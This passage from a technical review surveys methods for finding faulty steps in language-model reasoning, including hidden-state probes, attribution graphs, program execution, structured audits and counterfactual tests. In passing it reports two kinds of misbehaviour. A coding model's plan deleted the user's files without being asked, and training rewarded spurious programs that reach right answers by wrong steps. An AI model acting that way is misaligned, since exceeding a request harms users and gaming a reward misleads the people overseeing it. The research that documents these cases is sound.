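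| Subhnil and colleagues, 8B | Eleven features of the whole trace | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The most obvious difference is the amount of text. After one step, a trace contains few signs of how it will end. A complete trace shows how often the model backtracked, how much it wrote and where it put its final answer, all of which are among the eleven features. Late backtracking was a warning sign in the AIME traces that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi studied. Yuan and colleagues used an ordinary model, whose short solutions would contain less of it.

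The amount of training data probably matters too, because word counts need many examples to be useful. Yuan and colleagues had a few hundred problems, while the Qwen3 study had more than 35,000. The type of classifier matters less. When Subhnil and colleagues replaced theirs with logistic regression, the AUROC fell only to 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.74 for the larger one.

Other studies show a similar pattern. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a baseline that used only the uncertainty of the next token and the length so far had an AUROC of 0.59 after eight tokens, more than 0.21 below the probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, after 48 tokens, hidden states added 0.243 to a baseline built from token probabilities. But across answers to different questions, hidden states did not outperform every method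 that used the visible text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the baseline included information about the question, and adding hidden states improved the accuracy of predicting whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes when models wrote answers freely. But they also found a case where a model's answers hid a signal. A very small Qwen3 model was asked whether conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "yes" all 1,200 times. A probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Most of that signal was also in the model's output probabilities, since the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89.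 Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Hidden states can contain information that the text lacks, especially early in a trace. By the end of a long trace, simple features of the text capture most of what probes of those states can predict about the answer.

### Following the computation behind a step

Probes can show that a hidden state is associated with an error, but not how the model produced the error. Attribution graphs are an attempt to map the computation itself. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used them to judge individual steps written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary model. Their method has four stages:

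1. **Replace part of each layer.** Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which transforms the hidden state of each token. The researchers train a substitute, called a transcoder, to produce nearly the same output from the same input. It does so through a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features have a recognizable meaning, such as multiplication.
2. **Trace influence back from the output.** Starting from the model's scores for the next token, the method works out how much each active feature and each input token contributed. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, this is possible because the method freezes attention patterns and other nonlinear parts at their values for that input, so contributions simply add up. The result is a graph whose nodes are tokens, features and outputs, with weighted links between them.
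3. **Describe the graph in numbers.** The researchers keep the parts responsible for most of the influence, for example 80%. They then record properties such as the number of active features, how strongly they are active and how densely they connect.
4. **Classify the step.** A classifier learns from labelled examples which of these properties go with wrong steps.

The method judges each step separately, so a correct flag also locates the error. Zhao and colleagues tested it on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and grade-school word problems. A program labelled the steps for both kinds of expression. A larger Llama model labelled those for the word problems, and people reviewed a substantial share of its labels.

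| | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier, AUROC | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Best other method, AUROC | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Linear probe, AUROC | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Sound steps flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones | 79% | 37% | 80% |

The linear probe performed close to chance here, although the same general kind of probe scored 0.95 for Yuan and colleagues. The models and data differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap fits the view that judging a particular step is much harder than predicting whether the answer will be wrong.

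The graph classifier was clearly better than the other internal methods, but it would be a poor auditing tool for word problems. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would have to flag four-fifths of the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with a critic that reads the text. A calculator would find every false equation in the arithmetic, and a language model produced the labels for the word problems by reading the solutions.

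The classifier did not transfer well between tasks. When trained on arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 0.570 on word problems, below that of a simple measure based on the output scores. When trained on Boolean expressions, it had an AUROC of 0.444, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together brought the AUROC back up to 0.706. Errors in different tasks therefore seem to leave different patterns, so checking a new kind of reasoning would require labelled examples of it.

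Zhao and colleagues have some evidence of causation from two individual repairs. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and got 98. The graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In the other repair, they strengthened a feature that was not active enough.

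This is better causal evidence than a probe provides, since changing one feature changed the step and then the answer. But the multiplication feature was in the last layer, so turning it off may have blocked the wrong operation without removing its cause. Two successful cases also don't show how often such repairs would work.

### Limits on long traces

Attribution graphs are hard to use on long traces. Zhao and colleagues consider their method too computationally intensive for routine checking, and they avoided reasoning models because searching and backtracking would complicate the analysis. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which applies similar graphs to code, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, or roughly 90 words. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) simplifies a reasoning model's graph by including only the differences between that model and its base model.

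The substitute model is also only an approximation. In the layers that Subhnil and colleagues examined, the published transcoders for Qwen3 reproduced 34–56% of the variation in the original outputs. Their features still helped distinguish problems that were beyond the larger model from problems on which one step had ruined the trace. A classifier using these features had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method without internal states. This result is about identifying the type of failure and doesn't show whether the features can locate the wrong step.

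Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, avoided transcoders and could therefore analyze prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. They asked why a model preferred a wrong token to a right one:

difference = score of the wrong token − score of the right token

Their method divides this difference among the earlier tokens and hidden states. In one failure, the model wrote a comma although the user had forbidden them, and the analysis showed that the word "commas" had almost no influence against it.

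The method starts from a known error location. Four language models proposed the first token at which the output went wrong, and people checked the proposals shared by at least two models. Tan and colleagues also required that replacing the token put the model back on course. This test is good evidence that the choice of token mattered, but the evidence comes from rerunning the model, as in a resampling experiment, and not from the attribution.

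Only 17–41% of the failures, depending on the test, had a pair of tokens that met all the conditions. The share was highest in mathematics, but many of those cases remained unexplained. In one, a small Qwen3 model had written that 1.0175²⁰ is approximately 1.4, then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Neither the influence of the earlier tokens nor the graph of hidden states showed why. Tan and colleagues leave the study of errors that build up over several steps to future work.

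## How program outputs locate a faulty step

A model can write its reasoning as code instead of prose. An interpreter, the software that runs code line by line, then does the calculations and stores each step's inputs and output. An investigator can therefore examine a step without sampling rollouts or decoding hidden states.

### The pens problem as code

Here is the faulty solution to the pens problem as three lines of Python:

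```
pens = 12 * 8
to_pack = pens
bags = to_pack // 9
```

The double slash divides and rounds down. Each line names its result on the left and lists everything it uses on the right. The last line depends only on `to_pack` and the number 9, whereas in a prose trace a reader has to infer what each sentence relied on. The symbols also have fixed meanings, so two readers can't disagree about what a line does.

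The original trace began with the false statement that 12 × 8 = 92. This error doesn't occur in the program, because the model writes only the multiplication and the interpreter computes the result, 96.

The program still leaves out the broken pens, but the omission is easier to find. An investigator who prints the variables will see that `to_pack` is 96, the same as `pens`, although the shop threw 15 pens away. The code runs without an error message, so the investigator has to reread the question to notice that the number 15 is missing from the program.

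To find out whether that line caused the wrong answer, the investigator can set `to_pack` to 81 and run the last line by itself.

| Variable | Original value | Value after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| `pens` | 96 | 96 |
| `to_pack` | 96 | 81 |
| `bags` | 10 | 9 |

The answer changes from 10 to the correct 9. This test takes one run and has no sampling error, while estimating a step's advantage takes dozens of rollouts. But it shows only how the program's answer depends on one line, not what the model would have written next if it had got that line right. The investigator also has to know that the correct value is 81.

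The same method can show that an error is harmless, though whether a false value matters depends on the program's other lines. Setting `pens` to 92 in the faulty program still gives 10 bags, because 92 / 9 also rounds down to 10. In a corrected program, which subtracts 15, the same change would give 8 bags instead of 9.

### From word problems to visual programs

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) helped establish this division of labour in *PAL*. They showed Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, a few word problems with solutions in Python. Codex wrote a similar program for each new problem, and an interpreter ran it. On grade-school problems, the programs gave the right answer 72.0% of the time, compared with 65.6% for step-by-step prose from the same model. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 61.2% for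 the programs and 23.1% for the prose.

Most of that gap seems to come from arithmetic errors. Gao and colleagues compared prose traces for the original and large-number versions of 25 problems. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so the large numbers had probably caused mistakes in the calculation rather than the plan.

However, the prose trace that opens their paper has a different kind of error. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back from a grocery store. The trace calculates 200 − 132 − 6 = 62, subtracting the returned loaves when it should have added them. The arithmetic is correct, so an interpreter running the same expression would also return 62. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that running code makes the computed result exact but does not remove the need to set the problem up correctly.

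Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, tested whether adding a calculator to prose reasoning would work as well as writing programs. On grade-school problems, Codex scored 63.1% with prose, 65.4% when a calculator corrected the equations in the prose, and 71.6% with programs. They attribute the calculator's small effect to its rigid text processing, which missed many calculations. Even finding the calculations to check can be difficult in free-form prose. GPT-4 also did better with programs than with prose, scoring 97.2% against 92.0% on the same problems and 74.0% against 58.2% on one set of finance questions.

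Code can also contain free-form reasoning. When Chen and colleagues gave the model no examples to copy, it sometimes put its reasoning in comments, which the interpreter ignores. They discouraged this by making the model less likely to write the symbol that begins a comment.

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) extended the approach to images with a system called VisProg. To hide an actor's face, for example, a VisProg program calls one module to detect all the faces, another to select the actor's and a third to cover it with an emoji. The interpreter displays each module's input and output, including any boxes drawn on the image, so a user can see whether the detector missed the face or the selector selected the wrong one.

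Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 of these displays for each of four tasks. For questions about single images, the most common problem was a wrong program, found in 16% of the samples. For statements about pairs of images, the module that answered questions about each image was a larger problem, and they estimated that a better one could raise accuracy by up to 24%.

Users also rewrote some instructions after inspecting the failures in the displays, for example asking for the "most recent CEO of IBM" instead of the "CEO of IBM". The F1 score for naming people and objects rose from 63.7 to 75.7, and accuracy on image editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. These gains are on the same instructions that people had inspected, and no group rewrote instructions without the displays, so it is unclear how much the displays contributed.

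In *VDebugger*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) automated the inspection by training a critic model to read a record of every line a visual program ran and every variable it changed. One program had to determine whether some skiers wore jackets of the same color. It returned "yes" even though its variable `colors` contained two different values. The critic used this mismatch to identify the last line as faulty, and a second model rewrote that line.

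Wu and colleagues attributed 58% of errors in an initial evaluation to faulty program logic. With programs from a 7-billion-parameter model, their debugger raised the average score on six datasets from 51.7 to 53.6, and the largest gain on any one dataset was 3.2 points. Two existing debugging methods that relied on prompting alone lowered the average, to 51.4 and 48.7. The second of these also used intermediate values, so a record of those values is useful only if the critic can interpret it.

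Wu and colleagues labeled a program correct if its answer matched the dataset's, so their training data, like a final-answer reward, could accept a program with a faulty step. To create faulty examples, they had a model rewrite part of a program labeled correct until its answer was wrong.

### Program-like steps that never run

Many useful steps, such as working out which sport a phrase refers to, can't be written as a short Python function. Program Trace Prompting, the method in *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024), therefore has the language model simulate the program. The prompt describes several named functions and shows examples of their inputs and outputs, but contains no code for them. The model then writes a record of calls to these functions as if a program had run.

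To judge whether "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is plausible, the model calls `sport_for` on the player and gets "soccer", then calls it on the action and gets "NFL football and rugby". It passes both results to `consistent_sports`, which returns "False". The model writes all these outputs itself, so an output can be wrong even when the function and its inputs are right.

The format had little effect on a strong model's accuracy. On 23 varied tasks, Claude Sonnet averaged 86.4% with Program Trace Prompting and 85.5% with ordinary step-by-step prose. It did significantly better with the format on three tasks and significantly worse on two. But on six of these tasks, all five open models did worse with the format, by about 3 to 13 percentage points.

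Over 99% of the calls were well formed, so a program could extract the steps. Cohen and Cohen then read all of the roughly 80 traces with wrong answers in a sample set aside for this purpose. In 77.8% of these, they could mark a first step whose output was clearly wrong for its inputs, such as `sport_for` returning "rugby" for Cazorla. They call this a local error.

In the other 22.2%, every step looked correct by itself but the sequence was wrong. Most often, the model copied a value incorrectly between steps. For example, `sport_for` might return "soccer" for Cazorla, and the model might then pass "rugby" to `consistent_sports`. This can't happen in the pens program, where the interpreter carries the value of `to_pack` from one line to the next. More than 80% of these non-local errors came from three tasks. The errors were more common in tasks where the sequence of steps varied a lot between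 problems, but the number of steps made almost no difference.

A structured trace also makes it possible to ask whether a step really uses the inputs it lists. Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output depends only on the function and those inputs:

P(output | function, inputs) = P(output | function, inputs, all earlier text)

An ordinary Python calculation, like those in the pens program, meets this condition automatically, but a language model may not, because it can use anything earlier in its context.

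The listed inputs can be misleading. Cohen and Cohen removed the first input from `consistent_sports`, leaving one sport and nothing to compare it with. Accuracy was 98.4%, versus 97.4% for the intact version. The model had presumably read the missing sport from the earlier text.

They then forced the step to use only its listed input by running it in a separate prompt and inserting the result into the trace. The new output matched the original only 56.8% of the time, but the final answers were still right 97.4% of the time. When the model continued from the altered trace, it often added a second `consistent_sports` call, which could again use the earlier text, and got the right result. The final answers alone would not have shown the effect of the replacement.

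For their general test, Cohen and Cohen compared the correctness of the answer, the number of steps and the sequence of function names before and after a replacement. They also ran a control in which they cut the trace and had the model continue with nothing replaced, because restarting can itself change the rest of the trace.

Replacement made a significant difference for three of about 25 steps from language tasks. Two of those steps appeared to be non-modular, and the control left the third unclear. Among seven steps from more algorithmic tasks, one was non-modular, one was probably non-modular and three were unclear. Passing the test doesn't prove that a step is modular, since a larger sample might reveal a difference.

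A separate comparison used 16 kinds of step for which a Python function could calculate the correct output. The model got 97.5% of these steps right within a full trace and 91.0% when it ran each one alone. Running a step alone can therefore introduce an error that the original trace didn't contain.

A model simulating a program's execution can also make errors that a real interpreter would not. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) studied reasoning models that predicted what a program would do, and found that giving them a tool corrected 58% of the errors on which the researchers tried it.

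### Auditing medical calculations

Program Trace Prompting relies on examples in the prompt. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write in this format by default. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on structured traces, then applied GRPO with a reward for correct answers and proper formatting.

The main test was medical calculation. The model reads a patient's notes and applies either a formula or a set of rules, each of which may add points to a risk score. The prompt supplies the formula or rules, so an auditor knows which procedure the model should follow. In one example trace, the model uses the wrong measurement for one rule, skips another and doesn't check the units for a third, but still gets the right answer.

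Because each step has a name, inputs and an output, Leng and colleagues could load a trace into a table and write short checks for it, which they call structured audits. For example, an audit can compare the number of rules the model listed with the number it evaluated. The accompanying table shows how often traces failed some of these audits and how often the final answer was right.

| Audit | Traces that failed | Right answers among failures | Right answers among passes |
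|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: adds the points correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Rules: evaluates each rule once | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: looks up data once for each rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Formulas: arithmetic is exactly correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |
| Formulas: result is in the right format | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |

For all three rule audits in the table, traces that failed the audit were significantly more likely to have wrong answers than traces that passed. The two formula audits did not reliably show this difference. Almost half of the formula traces failed the arithmetic audit, but their answers were right as often as those of the traces that passed. This is probably due to rounding, since the audit requires exact equality and the test accepts any answer within a set tolerance. Failing the same audit also did not predict wrong answers when Leng and colleagues applied it to structured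 traces from Claude Sonnet 3.5. Mechanical checks can therefore flag many deviations that do not make the answer wrong.

Passing a rule audit is weak evidence that the answer is right, because more than half of the traces that passed still had wrong answers. Judging by the published percentages, the audit of the points total caught only about a quarter of wrong answers. The figures also don't show that skipping a rule caused the wrong answer, since problems with many rules may lead to both more skipped steps and more mistakes of other kinds. The audits do provide specific, repeatable findings, such as "the model listed six rules and evaluated five", which an auditor can confirm by looking at the trace.

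People have to write structured audits separately for each task. To avoid this, Leng and colleagues also tried typicality audits, which look only at the sequence of step names. They fitted simple probability models to these sequences, without using any information about which answers were right. One such model multiplies the probability of each name given the name before it:

P(sequence) = P(name 1) × P(name 2 | name 1) × P(name 3 | name 2) × …

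A trace with an unusual sequence gets a low probability. On the formula problems, one of the more elaborate models separated the traces well, with 97% of answers right in the most typical third and 72% in the least typical third. On the rule problems, the figures were 57% and 32% for a model that used only the frequency of each name.

This simpler model did almost as well on the formula problems too, although it ignores the order of the steps. Some of the signal may therefore come from the length of the trace, because each extra step multiplies the score by another probability below 1. On the rule problems, however, Claude's more typical traces were right less often, though this could be due to chance. A typicality audit also scores the whole trace, so it can help a reader choose which traces to read but doesn't locate the faulty step.

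The model trained on structured traces was no less accurate overall than one that Leng and colleagues trained in a similar way, from the same base model, on ordinary prose reasoning.

| Test | Structured traces | Prose traces |
|---|---|---|
| Medical formulas | 83.6% | 75.9% |
| Medical rules | 43.2% | 38.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 75.2% | 77.0% |
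| Average of all ten tests | 59.9% | 59.1% |

The medical gains may not come from the structure alone, because Claude models wrote the structured training examples, whereas the prose model learned the medical and mathematical tasks from the datasets' own solutions. The structured model compares much less favourably with long free-form reasoning in mathematics than in medicine. A similar-sized model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.0% on MATH500 and 53.4% on AIME problems, where the structured model scored 12.4%. On the medical tests, the distilled model did far worse than the structured one.

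### Letting a proof engine execute the steps

The audits above check a trace after a model has written it. *SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives the model much less to write. The system proves mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. At each step, a 135-million-parameter model chooses one of 194 operations and supplies its arguments. An engine carries out the operation with exact arithmetic and returns the new state. When the model finishes, a compiler turns the sequence of operations into a Lean proof.

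Suppose the task is to prove that x² − 6x + 13 is never negative. The model could choose to subtract the square (x − 3)², and the engine would calculate that 4 remains. A square is never negative, and neither is 4, so the statement holds. Real problems in this family have several variables and take five to seven steps. At the last step, the model must classify the remainder as zero, as one of the squares from 4 to 49, or as anything else.

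Zhou and Li first had the model write whole proofs as text. If a proof contains k numbers that must all be right, and each is right independently with probability p, then

P(valid proof) = pᵏ

On a small set of 20 problems, p was about 0.79 and k about 15, so the predicted success rate was about 3%, and one proof passed. On the main test of 218 problems, no proofs passed, even though the model had chosen the whole sequence of operations correctly for 117 of them. When the compiler wrote the text instead, 117 proofs passed.

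According to the system's records, the first error in each of the other 101 attempts was in the last step of the sequence. The model's confidence was little help in detecting these errors, since it assigned its wrong choice a probability of at least 0.9 in 55 of the 101 cases.

The records also suggested a cause. To classify the remainder, the model needed its current value, but the system showed it the value from one step earlier. Zhou and Li tested this explanation by supplying the current value and retraining. They also tested the alternative remedy of giving errors in the last step five times as much weight in training.

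| Remainder shown to the model | Proofs passed, normal training | Proofs passed, extra weight on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| One step out of date | 117 | 110 |
| Current | 191 | 172 |

Supplying the current value added 74 successful proofs, far more than chance variation in the test would explain. Giving the failed step extra weight in training didn't help in either condition. To find the right repair, the investigators needed to know both which step failed and what information the model had when it made the choice. A free-form trace provides no record of that information.

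The faulty step was unusually easy to locate, though, for two reasons. Every problem came with a reference solution, and a sequence counted as correct only if it matched exactly, so the first error was the first departure from the reference. The faulty decision also didn't need a language model, since a simple rule can classify the remainder. Zhou and Li left that decision to the model so that the score would measure the whole plan. All 27 remaining failures after the repair were again in the last step, where the model confused the listed squares with other numbers.

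Zhou and Li compared their system with two 7-billion-parameter models that write Lean proofs as text. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL passed 18 of the 218 problems, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed none. Zhou and Li don't treat this result as a ranking of reasoning ability. Neither model had access to the engine or the compiler, while their own model had trained on problems from the same generators and received each problem as structured data rather than words. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also solved none of 500 problems from Lean-Workbook, a public collection of problems similar to those it was built for. That may be partly because Zhou and Li used a heavily compressed version of the model.

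Coverage is the main cost of a fixed list of operations. Zhou and Li extended the list to 220 and tried it on Lean-Workbook.

| Lean-Workbook problems | Number |
|---|---|
| Readable by the library's own software | 132,378 |
| Within the scope of the operations | 48,106 |
| With a sequence that the system could turn into a proof and grade | 3,536 |
| Proved | 2,132 |

The paper reports a success rate of 60.29% on the 3,536 gradeable problems. Those successes make up 1.6% of all readable problems. A part of the system outside the model supplied some of the sequences. In a test where the model had to choose every operation itself, it proved 281 of 1,525 problems, or about 18%.

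In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) accept weaker guarantees in return for wider coverage. A language model first translates an ordinary free-form trace into steps with declared premises. A program then recalculates the arithmetic, checks that each premise appeared earlier and tests any conditions from the question that can be expressed as code. Another language model judges the remaining inferences one at a time. The resulting report identifies the faulty step, for example with a note that a calculation in step 12 gives 42 where the trace has 35.

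Before the translation, a separate model lists the facts and conditions in the question without seeing the trace. In the pens problem, it could list the 15 broken pens even though the solution left them out. Zhong and colleagues separated the two tasks because a translator that sees a faulty trace may omit the condition that the trace violates. They report higher accuracy after repairs on competition mathematics, robot planning and questions about family relationships. But the program checks only the translation, so if the translator silently corrects a false step or misreads a sound one, the report will describe a step that the original model never wrote.

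## Which errors program outputs still hide

Running a program shows what its lines compute, but not whether they correctly answer the question. In the pens problem, 15 of the 96 pens are broken and the rest go into bags of 9, so the answer is 9 bags. The table shows four faulty lines a model could write, all of which run without an error message.

| Fault | Faulty line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misstates the question | `to_pack = pens - 51` | 5 bags |
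| Follows a wrong plan | `to_pack = pens` | 10 bags |
| Reaches the right answer by a wrong route | `bags = pens // 9 - 1` | 9 bags |
| Calls a module that doesn't do what its name says | `to_pack = pens - count_broken(photo)` | Depends on what the module counts |

In the last row, `count_broken` is a neural network that takes a photo of the pens as input. If it has learned to count every pen without a cap as broken, the program looks correct but subtracts the wrong number.

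### Misstating the question

When a model mixes prose and code, a wrong number can enter the program from the prose. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes models that miscalculate a value in words and copy it into the next block of code as a fixed number. The interpreter can't detect the mistake, because the wrong number is still valid code.

THINC writes one short plan in prose and then only code, which leaves less room for arithmetic in words, but copying errors remain possible. Under the prompt used to generate its training examples, each block of code ran separately, and the model had to copy earlier results into the next block by hand.

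A program can also do something nobody asked for. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had 21 people review how six reasoning models planned 100 programming tasks. One task was to put certain files into a zip archive. The model's plan also deleted the original files afterwards to keep the folder clean. A reviewer can spot the deletion by comparing the plan with the request, but someone who reads only the code might think it was part of the task.

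Unhandled edge cases, such as missing values, were the most common fault, making up 32% of the problems in the study. These omissions are awkward to locate because there is no faulty line.

When a request is unclear, even a careful comparison of the code with the request may not show which line is wrong. In one task from *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a function had to remove the trailing separator (the slash or backslash between folder names) from each string in a list. The request did not say what to do with two separators in a row. The model's code removed both, but the tests required it to remove only one. Zhang and colleagues attributed 53.6% of the faults in the reasoning behind failed code to unclear or incomplete requests.

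### Wrong plans without a false equation

A wrong plan may leave no sign in the arithmetic. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) measured how often this happens with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model from Meta, on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems. The model solved only 27.8% of the 1,319 test problems on its first attempt. Software extracted and checked the equations in each trace. Of the wrong traces, 67.1% contained no false equation. The most common failures were wrong plans (23.8%) and misread questions (23.7%).

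In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. She therefore sells 9 eggs and makes $18. The model wrote:

1. 16 × 3 = 48
2. 48 − 3 = 45
3. 45 − 4 = 41
4. 2 × 41 = 82

Every equation is true, but the first multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, which makes no sense.

Hegde trained a detector to predict from the trace whether the answer was wrong. Besides the wording of the trace, it used four signals:

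- the share of the equations that are true
- how well the numbers in the trace match those in the question
- whether the trace calculates the quantity that the question asks for
- whether each step uses only numbers from the question or from earlier steps

The egg trace passed all four checks, and the detector did not flag it. The detector's overall AUROC was 0.741. But it flagged 12% of the traces with wrong plans and 18.3% of the correct traces, so it was worse than chance at detecting wrong plans.

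Hegde argues that nothing inside a trace shows that its plan is wrong, so the evidence has to come from outside the trace. This is true for mechanical checks like these four, but a language model that read the question could flag multiplying eggs laid by eggs eaten as an error. The study deliberately excluded such judges.

### Testing a plan by changing a number

Hegde's second method looks for evidence outside the trace by turning the trace into a program. It replaces each number in the equations with the matching quantity from the question or an earlier step. The egg trace becomes:

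```
a = eggs * eaten
b = a - eaten
c = b - baked
money = price * c
```

The test then has four steps:

1. Change one number in the question, such as the price of an egg.
2. Run the program with the new number to get a prediction.
3. Ask the model the changed question once.
4. Compare the model's answer with the prediction. A match supports the trace, and a mismatch refutes it.

The test doesn't use the correct answers, but the table includes them for comparison.

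| Question | Program's prediction | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 18 |
| Price changed from $2 to $5 | 205 | 450 | 45 |
| Eggs changed from 16 to 32 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

Both changes refute the trace, but the model answered both changed questions wrong, so its unreliability may explain the mismatches as much as the faulty plan does.

The method found a suitable number to change in 937 of the 1,319 problems, and the software could read the first trace for 847 of those.

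| Verdict | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |
| All | 268 | 579 | 31.6% |

Supported traces were correct 60.6% of the time, compared with a base rate of 31.6%. Some of that gain may come from easy questions, since a question that a model gets right with two sets of numbers is probably easy for it. The test also refuted 140 of the 180 wrong plans and 157 of the 185 misread questions, which the first detector had mostly missed.

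Refutation is much weaker evidence, because the test also refuted 45.5% of the correct traces. The model got only 28.6% of the changed questions right, and a mistake on one can make the test refute a sound trace. Hegde expects a stronger model to cause fewer false refutations but has not tested one.

A stronger model could make the test worse in another way. If the model makes the same mistake on both questions, its answer matches the prediction and the test supports the wrong trace. Repeated mistakes probably explain many of the 95 wrong traces that the test supported. Suppose the pens question changes from 12 boxes to 21. The faulty program predicts 18 bags, and a model that leaves out the broken pens again will also answer 18, although the correct answer is 17.

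Changing the number of broken pens could expose the omission if the model included them the second time. But Hegde's rules allow a number to change only if at least one of the model's attempts used it, so the test can miss the quantity that the model left out.

The method would also need changes to handle the long traces of reasoning models. Its software doesn't distinguish equations the model has kept from those it has discarded. Even when a refutation is justified, it applies to the whole program, so in the egg problem it wouldn't identify the first line as the mistake.

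### Right answers from wrong programs

Researchers who trained models to turn sentences into programs encountered this problem long before reasoning models existed. They call a program spurious if it gets the right result for the wrong reason. For example, *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016) describes a program that looks up a person's place of birth when the question asks for the place of death. The answer is still right if the person was born and died in the same city.

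Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, studied instructions for rearranging the people in a scene. One told a man wearing a yellow hat to move to the left of a woman in blue. These two programs produce the same final scene:

```
move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))
move(hasShirt(red), 1)
```

The first program follows the instruction, while the second works only because the man happens to be wearing a red shirt and position 1 is the right place. For each five-instruction example, Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 programs that reached the correct final scene, almost all of them spurious. That number is so high partly because their programming language had many ways to refer to the same person, so it is weak evidence of how common spurious programs are in mathematics.

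In Guu and colleagues' analysis, reinforcement learning gives the same reward to a correct program and a spurious one, which reaches the right answer by the wrong steps. The model tries likely programs more often, so the update favours whichever is already more likely. If the spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, it receives about 99% of the update. Spurious programs also tend to gain an early advantage, because there are more of them and short programs are easier to find by chance. Guu and colleagues made the search more random and spread the updates more evenly. This gives a rare correct program a better chance, but both kinds of program still earn the same reward.

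Running the program on other inputs can tell them apart. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) used a dataset in which each sentence appears with four different pictures, and the program must determine whether the sentence is true of each. A program that was right purely by luck would get all four right only one time in 16. In the pens problem, changing the number of broken pens from 15 to 33 would expose the line `bags = pens // 9 - 1`, which would still give 9 bags when the correct answer is 7. This test requires the correct answer for each new input. Hegde's test uses the model's own answer instead, so its verdict depends on how reliable the model is.

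Another option is to compare programs with each other. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) ran the candidate programs, took a majority vote based on the results and removed the programs that differed most from the rest. This filtering improved existing systems on two datasets, but a vote doesn't help if most of the candidates make the same mistake.

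### Modules that don't do what their names say

So far, the functions in these programs have had fixed meanings. In a neural module network, the functions are small neural networks that learn their jobs during training. To check whether "All the dogs are black" is true of a picture, such a network might run this program:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

To check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, the `find` module should select every dog, and `filter` should keep only the black ones. The claim is true if the two counts are equal. But if training rewards only the final answer, `find` doesn't have to learn to select every dog. For one picture, a network correctly answered "false" although `find[dogs]` had missed a dog, because `find` had done some of the filtering.

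Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how well each module did its own job. For programs about pictures, they used the following method:

1. An object detector proposes boxes around the things in the picture.
2. Each module gives every box a probability, and a box counts as selected if its probability is above 0.5.
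3. Experts draw the boxes that each module should have selected, for 536 examples.
4. A selected box is correct if it matches an expert's box closely enough, meaning that the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, could reach at most 0.89 because the detector did not always propose a suitable box. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct program for every example, so a low score could not come from a wrong program.

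| Version of the network | Answers correct | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Simpler counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Simpler counting, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Simpler counting, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| All three changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The first network, trained only on final answers, had the highest accuracy of the five, but its modules barely performed their intended functions. In one case `count` returned the correct number, three, although `find` had assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes.

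Each of the three changes made it harder for a module to do another module's work or easier for it to learn its own:

- **Simpler counting.** The flexible `count` module could examine the picture itself, so it did not need a correct selection from `find`. The simpler one received only the boxes and their probabilities.
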